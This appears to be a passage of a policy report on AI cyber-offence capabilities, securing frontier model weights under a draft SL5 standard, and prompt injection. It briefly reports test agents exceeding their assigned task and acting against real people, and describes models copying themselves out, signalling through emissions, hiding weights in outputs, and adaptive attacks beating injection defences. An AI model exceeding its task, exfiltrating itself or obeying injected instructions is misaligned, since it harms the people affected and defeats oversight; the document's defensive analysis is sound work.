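Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own.

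### Which limits disappear

Human experts take years to train. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computers can start another equally skilled copy almost at once, so access to the model becomes the scarce resource.

An attacker who rents a model can lose access to it suddenly. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its newest models for all customers after the US government restricted foreign access to them. Even parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). An attacker with a stolen or published model can't be cut off this way. Haigh expects models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to be published during 2027.

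AI labour is also cheap. RAND's top budget for an OC5 operation is $1 billion, which has to cover equipment as well as wages. If 1,000 people work full time for two years, that comes to $250 an hour per person. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour.

These prices make RAND's lowest grade, OC1, hard to apply. An amateur with $1,000 belongs in that grade, but could pay for five median attempts at a network that AISI had expected no 2026 model to defeat. AISI disabled the model's safeguards for the test, so the amateur would still need a copy without them, as well as a way into the network.

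Unlike people, models do not tire. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt lasted 42.6 hours, longer than a normal working week. But during long attempts, software that condenses an agent's earlier work may drop a detail that matters later, such as a password that failed on one machine but would work on another. More computing still seems to help on balance. AISI found that Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens.

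Coordination is probably easier for copies of a model than for people, but it still takes work. A team of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 1,000 contains 499,500. Human organisations deal with this through managers and meetings. Copies of a model share everything they learned in training, but not what each one discovers during an attack. If one copy finds a password, it has to send it to the others, and every message takes up part of the limited amount of text they can process at once. The attempts at The Last Ones were independent of one another, so the results can't show how well a thousand copies would work together.

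Fear of arrest restrains human attackers, but a model cannot be imprisoned. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. A human tester who did the same might have faced prosecution. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident was one of several in the industry that year, including the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

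The people who launch an AI attack still have something to lose. Police may catch a criminal who used an agent, and a state has to consider how its target would retaliate. A failed attempt can also reveal a zero-day flaw to the defender, who then fixes it. An attacker who paid $500,000 for that flaw has good reason to make its agents avoid detection, however they would behave on their own.

### What computing power does not buy

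Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and running a thousand more copies would probably not have changed the result. Human teams have less of this problem because their members learned different things in different places. An attacker can get some of this variety by combining models. When AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a test version of its own systems, it found that the models had different strengths.

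A model's abilities are also less even than a human expert's. AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular on attacks against real software and hardware, shows how far results can vary. Although GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run of Zero Energy, it succeeded in 63 percent of Irregular's easy tasks and only 30 percent of the medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14 and 15 percent, so the difficulty labels barely predicted which tasks that model would find hard.

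Some parts of a large operation need people. Thiergart and colleagues include physical intrusion, insiders and tampering with suppliers among the ways an OC5 attacker might get in. An AI agent could write to an employee, or help choose whom to approach, but it cannot carry a device past a guard or take a job in the building. The access that OC5 attackers have developed over decades is even harder to replace. If a foreign service placed an agent at a chip supplier 15 years ago, a rival cannot get the same access this year by buying more computers.

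Some of the best-protected systems are on networks with no outside connection, which an AI agent on the internet cannot reach unless a person or a piece of equipment carries the attack inside. A state that already has spies and suppliers in place could therefore gain a great deal from AI, while a small group with the same model might never reach the target. The exception is a model that the developer runs inside the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat.

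### Time horizons

METR compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. It works out how long a skilled person takes on each of a set of tasks, mainly in software. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate. Task length is measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or take all day.

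AISI uses the same approach for cyber tasks but usually reports the 80 percent horizon. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's collection, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

A model's 80 percent horizon is always shorter than its 50 percent horizon, often by a wide margin. Suppose the odds of success halve every time a task doubles in length. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and a 50 percent chance means odds of 1 to 1. The odds must halve twice to get from the first to the second, so the task must double in length twice, which makes the 50 percent horizon four times as long as the 80 percent one. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80 percent horizon of four hours. If the odds fell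 more slowly with length, the gap would be wider.

The right figure for a planner depends on how much a failed attempt would hurt the attacker. A criminal who can try again for $168 may accept even odds. A spy service that expects only one chance before the defender notices would care much more about the 80 percent figure.

Neither figure is reliable for the newest models. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. AISI has a similar limit. Only six of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and it has timed few people on any of the six. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. To estimate a model's horizon, researchers need tasks that it often fails. Without them, the data don't show where its success rate starts to fall, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve the researchers chose.

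A time horizon also does not correspond to a number of staff. AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as finding flaws in websites, and a model that reliably completes each one may still be unable to plan a campaign lasting months.

### Adding up hours and attempts

Suppose an OC5 operation employs 1,000 people for two years, at 2,000 hours a year each. That makes 4 million hours of work, 200,000 times the 20 hours that AISI estimates for The Last Ones. It doesn't follow that a model which can finish the simulation has one 200,000th of the strength of an OC5 attacker, or that 200,000 copies of the model would match the operation.

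Dividing the hours is not a valid comparison because they cover different kinds of work. People in an OC5 operation may spend months developing a new type of attack, winning an employee's trust or waiting for a delivery they can tamper with. The Last Ones includes none of this, and its agents start inside an undefended network, where 20 hours of skilled work is enough to take everything.

Multiplying also fails because completing a task many times does not show that the copies could complete a harder one. With enough computers, 200,000 copies could complete a huge number of simulated attacks, but they might all get stuck at the same point in a well-defended network. Multiplying can also understate the threat from AI attackers. Copies can search thousands of programs for flaws at the same time, so the defender has much less time to react than against a human operation, which cannot fit two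 years of work into a day by hiring more people.

The comparison must also account for the number of attempts. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When each attempt has a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one success is 9.6 percent after ten attempts and more than 99.9 percent after 1,000. A human team could hardly make 1,000 serious attempts on one target, but someone with enough computing power might.

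But attempts on the same target all depend on the same weaknesses. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the network has a weakness the model can exploit, and that if it does, each attempt has a 10 percent chance of finding it. A single attempt then has a 1 percent chance of success, as before. But the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is only 6.5 percent, and with 1,000 attempts it is still only about 10 percent, because more attempts don't help if the weakness doesn't exist. The Zero Energy results look more like this than like independent attempts, since both Astra models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

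A defender who learns from failed attempts can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt after another, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's overall chance of success is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 percent. An attacker who launched all the attempts together might succeed before the defender could respond, but would be much easier to notice.

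The simple formula is more realistic for attackers, including many criminals, who try 1,000 different organisations and do not care which one they breach. A foreign service that wants one particular model has far fewer ways to benefit from making many attempts.

### The claim about classified systems

On June 11, 2026, US Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had needed only "hours" to break into nearly all of the government's classified systems. His statement seemed to provide evidence that simulations cannot, and he named General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source.

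An unnamed US official later gave a narrower account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours. The official said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

Finding a weakness is very different from reaching something valuable, because an attacker still has to turn the weakness into a working attack and use it to get there. In April, most of Mythos Preview's attempts at The Last Ones got well into the network but fell short of the goal.

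Other reports also suggest something less dramatic than a break-in. Defense One reported that The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, wrote that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was authorised testing of internal networks. The Next Web (2026) stressed that nobody had broken in from outside and that the Associated Press account rested on a single unnamed official. The Economist's editor also relied on an unnamed official, possibly the same one. Warner named his source, but he was relaying a conversation, and the NSA declined to comment.

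More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders doubted that Mythos was exceptional. In a letter to the government, they called the models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. But many of them also used other models for security work, so they had a basis for comparing them. If they were right, keeping Mythos away from attackers would help less than Warner's statement implies.

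It is safer for planners to use the narrower account. It would still be serious, because a model found weaknesses in some of the government's most sensitive systems within hours. But planners cannot use it to estimate what a foreign attacker could do without knowing how many systems the testers examined, how severe the flaws were or what access the model had at the start.

### What to record instead

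RAND's headcounts remain useful for the parts of an attack that people carry out, such as bribery and burglary. For the parts that AI carries out, a government would learn more from six measurements, each for a named model and target. The table applies them to Zero Energy.

| Measure | What to record | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Successes and total attempts | 12 of 12 |
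| Cost | Cost per attempt, counting failures | Median of $168 |
| Speed | Time from the start to the goal | Median of 15.4 hours; fastest run 5 hours 18 minutes |
| Parallel attempts | How many copies the attacker can run at once, and whether they use the same model | Depends on the attacker's computing power |
| Chance of detection | Share of attempts that a working security team notices in time to stop them | Not measured, since no team was on duty |
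| Access required | Connections, passwords and inside help at the start | Network connection and unintended reach into internal systems, but no passwords |

The access entry deserves the most scrutiny when a government applies such a result to its own systems. AISI plans to test future versions of Zero Energy from outside the network and from inside it, which would show separately how hard it is to get in and how hard it is to move around afterwards. A government could itself estimate the chance of detection by running the same kind of attack on a copy of its own network, with its usual security team on duty but not told when the test will begin.

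## Building layers of protection around the weights

Any protective measure will sometimes fail. A guard may look away, a program may contain a zero-day, and a trusted employee may take a bribe. Defence in depth means using several layers, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. This helps less if the layers are likely to fail together.

### Why the layers must differ

Suppose a company protects its weights with three layers, each of which fails to stop one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail in one attack in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

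Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of a single flaw that defeats all three layers. They might all run on the same operating system, or one administrator might hold the passwords to all of them. The chance of total failure rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about one in 48. The shared flaw accounts for about 95 percent of that risk.

Adding a fourth layer with the same flaw would barely help. Even if it stopped nine attacks in ten when the flaw was absent, the chance of total failure would only fall to about one in 50. Halving the chance of the shared flaw, without adding any layer, would cut it to about one in 91. A planner who can make only one more improvement should look first at what the existing layers have in common.

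The layers should come from different suppliers, work in different ways and be controlled by different people. Two firewalls from one manufacturer may contain the same bug. Two programs from different manufacturers may both fail if an attacker controls the computer they run on, so at least one barrier should not depend on software. Even very different layers can fail together if one person can switch them all off. However, variety gives staff more products to learn and maintain, and Thiergart and colleagues repeat a warning from NIST that this extra complexity can lead to mistakes.

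### The draft standard, layer by layer

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began in March 2025, wrote the draft SL5 standard. About 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Version 0.1 is only a partial standard, so a company that did everything in it would still fall short of SL5. Later versions will add its measures to the US military's existing requirements for classified cloud systems.

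NIST has begun related work and in July published an initial public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

#### Shielded rooms

The outermost layer is the building, which has to stop people from walking in, hiding listening devices or picking up the faint signals that computers give off. The draft adapts the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. It calls such rooms Red Zones and requires any equipment with a network path to protected information to be inside one. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and there are no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which makes it hard to slip in behind someone else.

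Racks that process the protected models also need their own shielding, which weakens escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding guards against both outsiders with antennas and the models themselves. According to Thiergart and colleagues, an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send a hidden message.

Under this layer, researchers could not bring in wireless devices, hold video calls or log in from home. The draft allows offices far from the data centre, such as in San Francisco, so not all engineers would have to move. But each office has to meet the same construction rules.

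#### An air-gapped network

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, which blocks attackers who depend on the internet but also rules out serving customers. According to the draft, this restriction will become more acceptable as models begin to automate AI research, because a growing share of the models' value will then come from work inside the company.

The air gap slows down small jobs. A researcher who wants a new software library or dataset cannot download it directly, because outside material has to wait in a separate area for screening. The gap applies only to outside networks. A company can still connect its protected sites to one another, and an attacker may be able to reach the lines between them.

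#### Weight enclaves

An air gap does little against threats already inside, such as a dishonest employee or a model that tries to copy itself out. The draft therefore puts the weights in a smaller isolated area, the weight enclave. Systems that train the model, run it or examine its internal workings operate there because they need direct access to the weights. Everyone else sends requests into the enclave and receives answers.

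AI-designed experiments run outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges. This lets researchers try untested code without running it next to the weights. The arrangement mainly inconveniences researchers whose work produces a lot of data. For example, a scientist who records a model's internal activity may have to analyse the recording inside the enclave because it is too large to send out.

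#### Signed code only

An intruder inside the enclave would need software to find the weights, read them and send them out. Under the draft, machines there block all code by default. A program runs only if the company has tested it and added a digital signature, which lets the machine check that nobody has changed the code since.

The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave, so every change must be tested and signed first. This would slow down researchers more than most of the other rules, because they often write a few lines of code, look at the result and immediately try something else.

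Signing individual programs is not enough, because an attacker may be able to combine several approved operations into one that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible solutions. The chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved order, or the company could merge them into larger blocks that it has checked for leaks. It is still unknown whether either approach works for ordinary training and research.

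#### Two encryptors from different suppliers

A foreign intelligence service could tap the cable between two of the company's sites. To make the tapped data useless, the draft requires at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in series, at each connection. The requirement is based on the NSA's "Rule of Two". If one device has a flaw or a backdoor, the other still protects the data.

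Passing data through two devices applies the arithmetic above directly, but it makes the connection less reliable. If each device is out of service 1 percent of the time, the link is down about 2 percent of the time, and researchers at the remote office lose access to the model whenever it is. The draft has not settled how to provide backups for devices that block all traffic when they fail.

#### Chips that distrust their own computers

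A company can encrypt weights on a disk, but a chip has to use them unencrypted when it calculates. In a data centre, the AI chips sit inside ordinary computers that give them work. Someone who takes over one of those computers might be able to read the weights from the chip's memory.

Under the draft's proposals, AI chips would control access to their own memory, even if an attacker controlled the computer around them. They would run only signed code and encrypt the data they send to one another. Before receiving sensitive data, a chip would prove to other machines its identity and what software it was running. If someone tried to open a chip, it might erase its contents.

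Current chips fall short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation depends partly on the computer's main processor, and manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. A company has to ask for the missing features before the manufacturer finishes the design, years before delivery. Its researchers may then have to choose between the newest chip and a safer one.

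Outside experts also gave hardware a high priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists to rank areas of work by importance. Hardware protection for running AI systems came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights came eighth.

#### Vetting and two-person rules

The staff measures are meant to stop spies, bribed employees and people acting under threat. The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access at level 1 to custody of the weights at level 5. Everyone fills in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. It repeats the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

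The restrictions also cover employees' private lives. From level 3, employees have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At level 4 they also have to give notice of travel, and level 5 adds restrictions that continue after they leave the job.

Only level 5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. This could be very expensive, because every place with access to the SL5 network has to be in a Red Zone, so a level 4 researcher would need an escort for the whole working day. A company would have to vet most of its researchers to the highest level or employ a lot of escorts.

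Critical operations on the weights also need approval from two people, including at least one level 5 custodian. If one custodian in 100 secretly worked for a foreign service and the company paired custodians at random, about one pair in 10,000 would consist of two spies. The real risk is higher, because a service with two agents would try to get them onto the same shift. Rotating the pairs makes this harder, but it doesn't help much if the same weakness in vetting has let in a dozen agents.

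#### The supply chain

A state can also attack equipment before it reaches the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. Because all the layers would share this flaw, even three good ones would provide almost no protection.

The draft recommends keeping an inventory of suppliers and their importance, passing security requirements down to subcontractors, and inspecting critical parts with X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. It also recommends using several suppliers for critical parts where feasible, and other safeguards where there are too few suppliers to choose from. Researchers would wait longer for new equipment, and might not get a promising component if its maker had not passed the checks.

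Inspecting chips can make an attacker's job harder, particularly if the attacker doesn't know which ones the company will examine, though it can't prove that a complex chip hasn't been tampered with.

### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

The draft requires hardware at the edge of the weight enclave to cap how much data can leave each second. The cap doesn't depend on detecting an attack, so it works even if every alarm fails.

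The table shows how long a theft would take if the thief could use all the permitted bandwidth. Internet companies usually advertise speeds in megabits, and a megabyte is eight megabits.

| Outbound limit | Full weights (2 terabytes) | Weights compressed to a quarter (500 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 16 kilobytes a second | 4 years | 1 year |

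Compression matters because a thief does not need a perfect copy. Rounding 16-bit weights to four bits, for example, makes the file four times smaller. The rounded model may perform somewhat worse, but a thief who would otherwise have to wait months might accept that. A company should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful, and allow for better compression in the future.

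Under the draft, each organisation chooses its own limit, based on the size of its model and its threat model, so that theft would take unacceptably long. The draft gives no number and lists the exact thresholds among its open questions. It also assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and says an organisation needs other controls if this is not true.

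A very low limit on outgoing data would also restrict legitimate work. At roughly four bytes per token, 16 kilobytes a second allows about 4,000 tokens a second. If each AI research agent writes 50 tokens a second, only 80 agents could send out everything they write, and an automated laboratory might use thousands of agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only results. The protected model could also write a short experiment plan for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

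The limit has to apply to all copies of the weights combined. If two enclaves hold the same model, a thief can take half from each and finish in half the time. The limit also does not protect short secrets. A 100-kilobyte description of a training method would pass through even the slowest connection in the table in about six seconds.

### Finding weights hidden in a model's answers

A company that sells access to a model can't impose such a tight limit, because its data centres may send out hundreds of gigabytes of answers a day. An attacker who controls one of its servers could hide the weights in those answers, a technique called steganography. A program might write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The reply would look normal to the customer, but an accomplice could decode it.

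Simple filters can catch long strings of numbers or text that reads strangely. They are much less useful against an attacker who makes small changes to natural sentences.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a stronger check. It relies on the way a language model chooses each token:

1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token.
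2. The software picks one using random-looking numbers, which it generates from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers.
3. A separate, trusted server receives the question, the answer and the seed. It repeats the calculation and checks whether the model would really have picked those tokens.

Checking the answer takes less computing time than generating it again. The trusted server already has the whole text, so it can process many tokens at once, typically with three to ten times the throughput of generation.

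Small rounding differences between machines sometimes cause an uncompromised server to produce a different token. The check has to allow for these differences, so an attacker can hide information within the tolerance. If computers were perfectly consistent, the check would detect every token the attacker changed.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on several published models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, they cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what would otherwise have been possible. With that reduction, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and an attacker who went faster would risk detection.

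Compression shortens this period too. If a quarter-size copy is good enough, 200 days becomes 50, or five if the service also sends out ten times as much data. Frontier models may behave differently from the much smaller ones in the tests.

The rate of false alarms is uncertain. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 percent in their abstract but as 0.01 percent in the main text. A million checks of honest output would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. A security team could probably investigate 100 false alarms, but might start to ignore 10,000.

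The method also fails to catch leaks when someone trains or persuades the model to reveal its weights, because the check passes any answer the model would normally produce. The trusted server needs access to the same model, so the company has another copy to protect.

Output checking could work well with a bandwidth limit because the two fail in different ways. A limit of 1 megabyte a second allows about 86 gigabytes a day. If an attacker could hide stolen data in only 0.5 percent of that, taking two terabytes would require nearly 13 years, or a little over three with fourfold compression. This assumes that everything leaving the enclave is text the server can check. A single unchecked channel for log files would cut that time to days or weeks.

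### RAND's data centre for finished models

A government that only wants to use a model, not train one, may be able to choose a simpler design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers.

The design splits the facility into strictly separate parts and controls the flow between them with data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. One way to build a data diode is to put a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other. Even an attacker who takes over the software at both ends cannot send anything backwards.

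A data diode can't keep the weights in by itself, because the model's answers have to leave and the weights could leave by the same route. RAND therefore also proposes formal verification of the rules for communication between the parts. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification, which is far more reliable than running many test cases. But a proof can't show that the specification covers every danger, or that a factory built the chip as designed.

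Formal verification is only practical for simple systems, so the design leaves out as much as possible. In a related exercise, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed each step in a data centre's work, and removed every step and feature they could. The resulting facility has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and strict limits on what anyone can carry in. It works intermittently, and its users have to accept delays.

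Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". The SL5 draft mostly takes that approach by adding requirements to an existing catalogue. It has less freedom to remove features because it has to support researchers who write new code and train new models, which they could not do in a facility with fixed software.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its facility design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency could use one to analyse documents it already holds. The design would be a poor fit for a public chatbot or an agent that has to browse the internet.

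RAND says that such facilities can be built today with proven technology, although it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The new proposal avoids many of the hardest problems by giving up training and most ordinary uses. It still calls for detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet shown that a working facility would stop a determined state.

Nevo proposes small government pilot sites that run models but do not train them. A company that discovers only after training how capable its model is could move the weights to one of these sites for protection. The weights would still have been exposed during training, so moving them could not undo an earlier theft.

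### What only a state can supply

Even a very rich company can't build some layers on its own, and vetting is the clearest case. A company can search public records and interview an applicant's friends, but it can't check the applicant's name against secret intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, and say that companies may need the government's help.

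State laws can limit private vetting further. Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, which gives job applicants the right to a copy of certain background reports. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a specialist in economic espionage told the US Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because the report might show a spy what the company knows. If the government did the vetting, it could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

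The US government took a first step in June 2026, when the president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies in a memorandum to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. The memorandum lists help with vetting as one option. It is not yet clear how much help companies will get.

A state can contribute several other things:

- **Intelligence about attackers.** Spy agencies may know which companies a foreign service is targeting and what methods it uses. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance.
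- **Restricted technology.** Governments and their contractors can use NSA-certified encryptors that meet a higher standard than the draft's minimum. Nevo also wants the US government to share methods of protecting hardware against tampering, some of which it has kept to itself.
- **A view of the whole supply chain.** A single company sees mostly its own suppliers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres with help from the departments responsible for defence and homeland security.
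- **Physical defence.** A company can hire guards to stop burglars, but only a state can lawfully defend a site against another state's soldiers.
- **Deterrence.** A state can threaten sanctions or retaliation. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first in the ranking by importance.

The state may also have to provide money. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He thinks the government should own them and public-private partnerships should run them. He also wants the NSA and other agencies to attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using methods that private testers can't use.

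Government help can give AI companies shared weaknesses. If every company relied on the same clearance office and the same certified encryption device, one spy in the office or one flaw in the device could expose all of them. Companies should therefore keep their own checks even when the government offers better ones.

### Open questions about vetting and distributed training

The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. Government clearances may not solve the problem either. Thiergart (2025, *Security*), who co-leads the task force, said in a talk that the US process was too slow for the AI industry. She also pointed to the large number of foreign staff in critical positions, many of whom companies could not replace.

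Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A ban on foreign staff would therefore remove much of the workforce, and some of those people might go to work for a rival country. Just Security recommends looking at a person's contacts and conduct, with deeper checks for the few who could move weights or disable safeguards. These checks will miss some well-prepared agents, so the two-person rules and technical limits are also needed.

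The draft would also make it hard to spread a large training run over several data centres, which developers may want to do because one site may not have enough power or chips. The machines normally have to exchange updates often, and an update can be about as large as the model. Under the draft, each enclave has to fit in one facility, and anything above the bandwidth limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. At 1 megabyte a second, a single two-terabyte update would take 23 days to send.

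Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative solution for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to the results. Each site would work separately for a day, then couriers would carry its updates to the other sites, so the sites could combine their work only about 90 times in a 90-day training run. Nobody has shown that a frontier model trained this way would be as good as one trained in the usual way.

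The alternative is a fast connection between the sites, but even several encryptors in series might not protect a long-distance line against the most capable states. If they would not, a developer would have to fit the whole training run into one very large facility, find a method that needs much less communication between sites, or accept weaker protection.

### Would isolation slow research too much?

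Many of these measures slow research, and the task force does not deny it. Thiergart said that the strict division of information usual in secret US programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She added that engineers would not want to move to a data centre in the desert.

The task force's main reply is that companies do not have to take on these burdens yet. It wants them to prepare the buildings, chips and procedures now so that they can switch to SL5 quickly when they need it. The target for the switch is three to six months in IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the institute that has hosted the project, and six months in the 2026 draft. Nevo similarly argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress.

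The design is also meant to limit how much work slows down after the switch. Researchers can work from city offices and run untested code outside the enclaves. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. These could provide the first real measurements of the slowdown.

The reply is convincing about preparation, which costs money but leaves daily research mostly unchanged. It is less convincing about the switch to SL5. A company would need SL5 most when its models were beginning to automate research, but a few months' delay at that point could make it lose the lead, so its managers would have a strong incentive to wait a little longer before switching.

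They may not have the choice in time, because IST considers it likely that, on the current path, AI will reach the thresholds for automated research before SL5 is available. A government that wants the option should therefore agree in advance what would trigger the switch and who would decide. It should also ask companies to practise working under the restrictions for a few weeks, so that the first serious test does not come during their most important training run.

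## Protecting systems in use from manipulation

An isolated facility suits a model that few people use. Most government systems have to read material from outside and answer people, so guarding the weights protects only part of them. For example, an assistant that handles a ministry's incoming mail might read each message, search the ministry's files for relevant material and send a reply. Even if nobody copies its weights, a stranger can put text in front of the model by writing to the ministry, and can read whatever it sends back.

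Outside text is dangerous because a language model receives the ministry's standing instructions, an official's request and a letter from the public as one sequence of tokens. The model has to infer which text to obey from the wording and any markers between the parts, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to do something its safeguards forbid. With the mail assistant, the attacker would be an official with an account. He might get the assistant to compile his colleagues' medical records by calling the request a training exercise.

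In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for an honest user. Suppose an official asks the model to summarise the morning's mail, and one letter contains an instruction to find a confidential file and send it to an outside address. If the model obeys, it sends the attacker the file while still giving the official an ordinary-looking summary.

Prompt injection is a bigger worry for this ministry than misuse by its own officials. The ministry can vet officials, log their requests and dismiss any who abuse the system, but anyone can send it a letter containing instructions meant to manipulate the system.

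Developers have published many defences against both attacks, often reporting that they stopped almost every attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 of these defences. They acted as adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their method until something works.

In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote a batch of inputs, scored each one by how close it came to success, and used the results to write a better batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising inputs. In another, the researchers also trained the attacking model on its scores, so it improved as it went along. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences by hand.

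| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions mark the trusted text, repeat the user's request or tell the model to refuse harmful ones | More than 95 percent against all three defences |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96 to 100 percent against all three |
| Filtering | A separate program flags suspicious text | More than 90 percent against three, 71 percent against the fourth |
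| Hidden checks | The system runs a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 95 percent against one; the other failed in every case |

These results differed sharply from those of earlier tests, in which two of the prompting defences had let through as little as 1 percent of a fixed collection of attacks, and one of the training defences 2 percent.

These percentages come from different sets of tasks, so they can't show which defence is best. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power. In the filter tests, their program had access to the filter's confidence score for each attempt, but a stranger writing to a ministry would not. Still, secrecy helped less than one might hope. Against one of the hidden checks, an attack that wasn't adapted to the defence succeeded 76 percent of the time.

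The contest participants had only limited information about the systems, yet they broke every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the automated search on a selection of tasks, and the participants succeeded on all of them while the search succeeded on 69 percent. The human figure is for the whole group, so at least one participant succeeded on each task. A ministry similarly has to withstand the most inventive of the people who write to it. The tests used models available in 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but a ministry would need a new adaptive test to know.

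### Why a fixed list of attacks is a poor test

A defence that blocks 999 attacks on a list of 1,000 has a failure rate of 0.1 percent if attackers pick from the list at random. But an attacker who finds the one input that works will send it every time, and the failure rate will be close to 100 percent. Security therefore depends on whether the attacker can find any input that works, which a defence's average score does little to measure.

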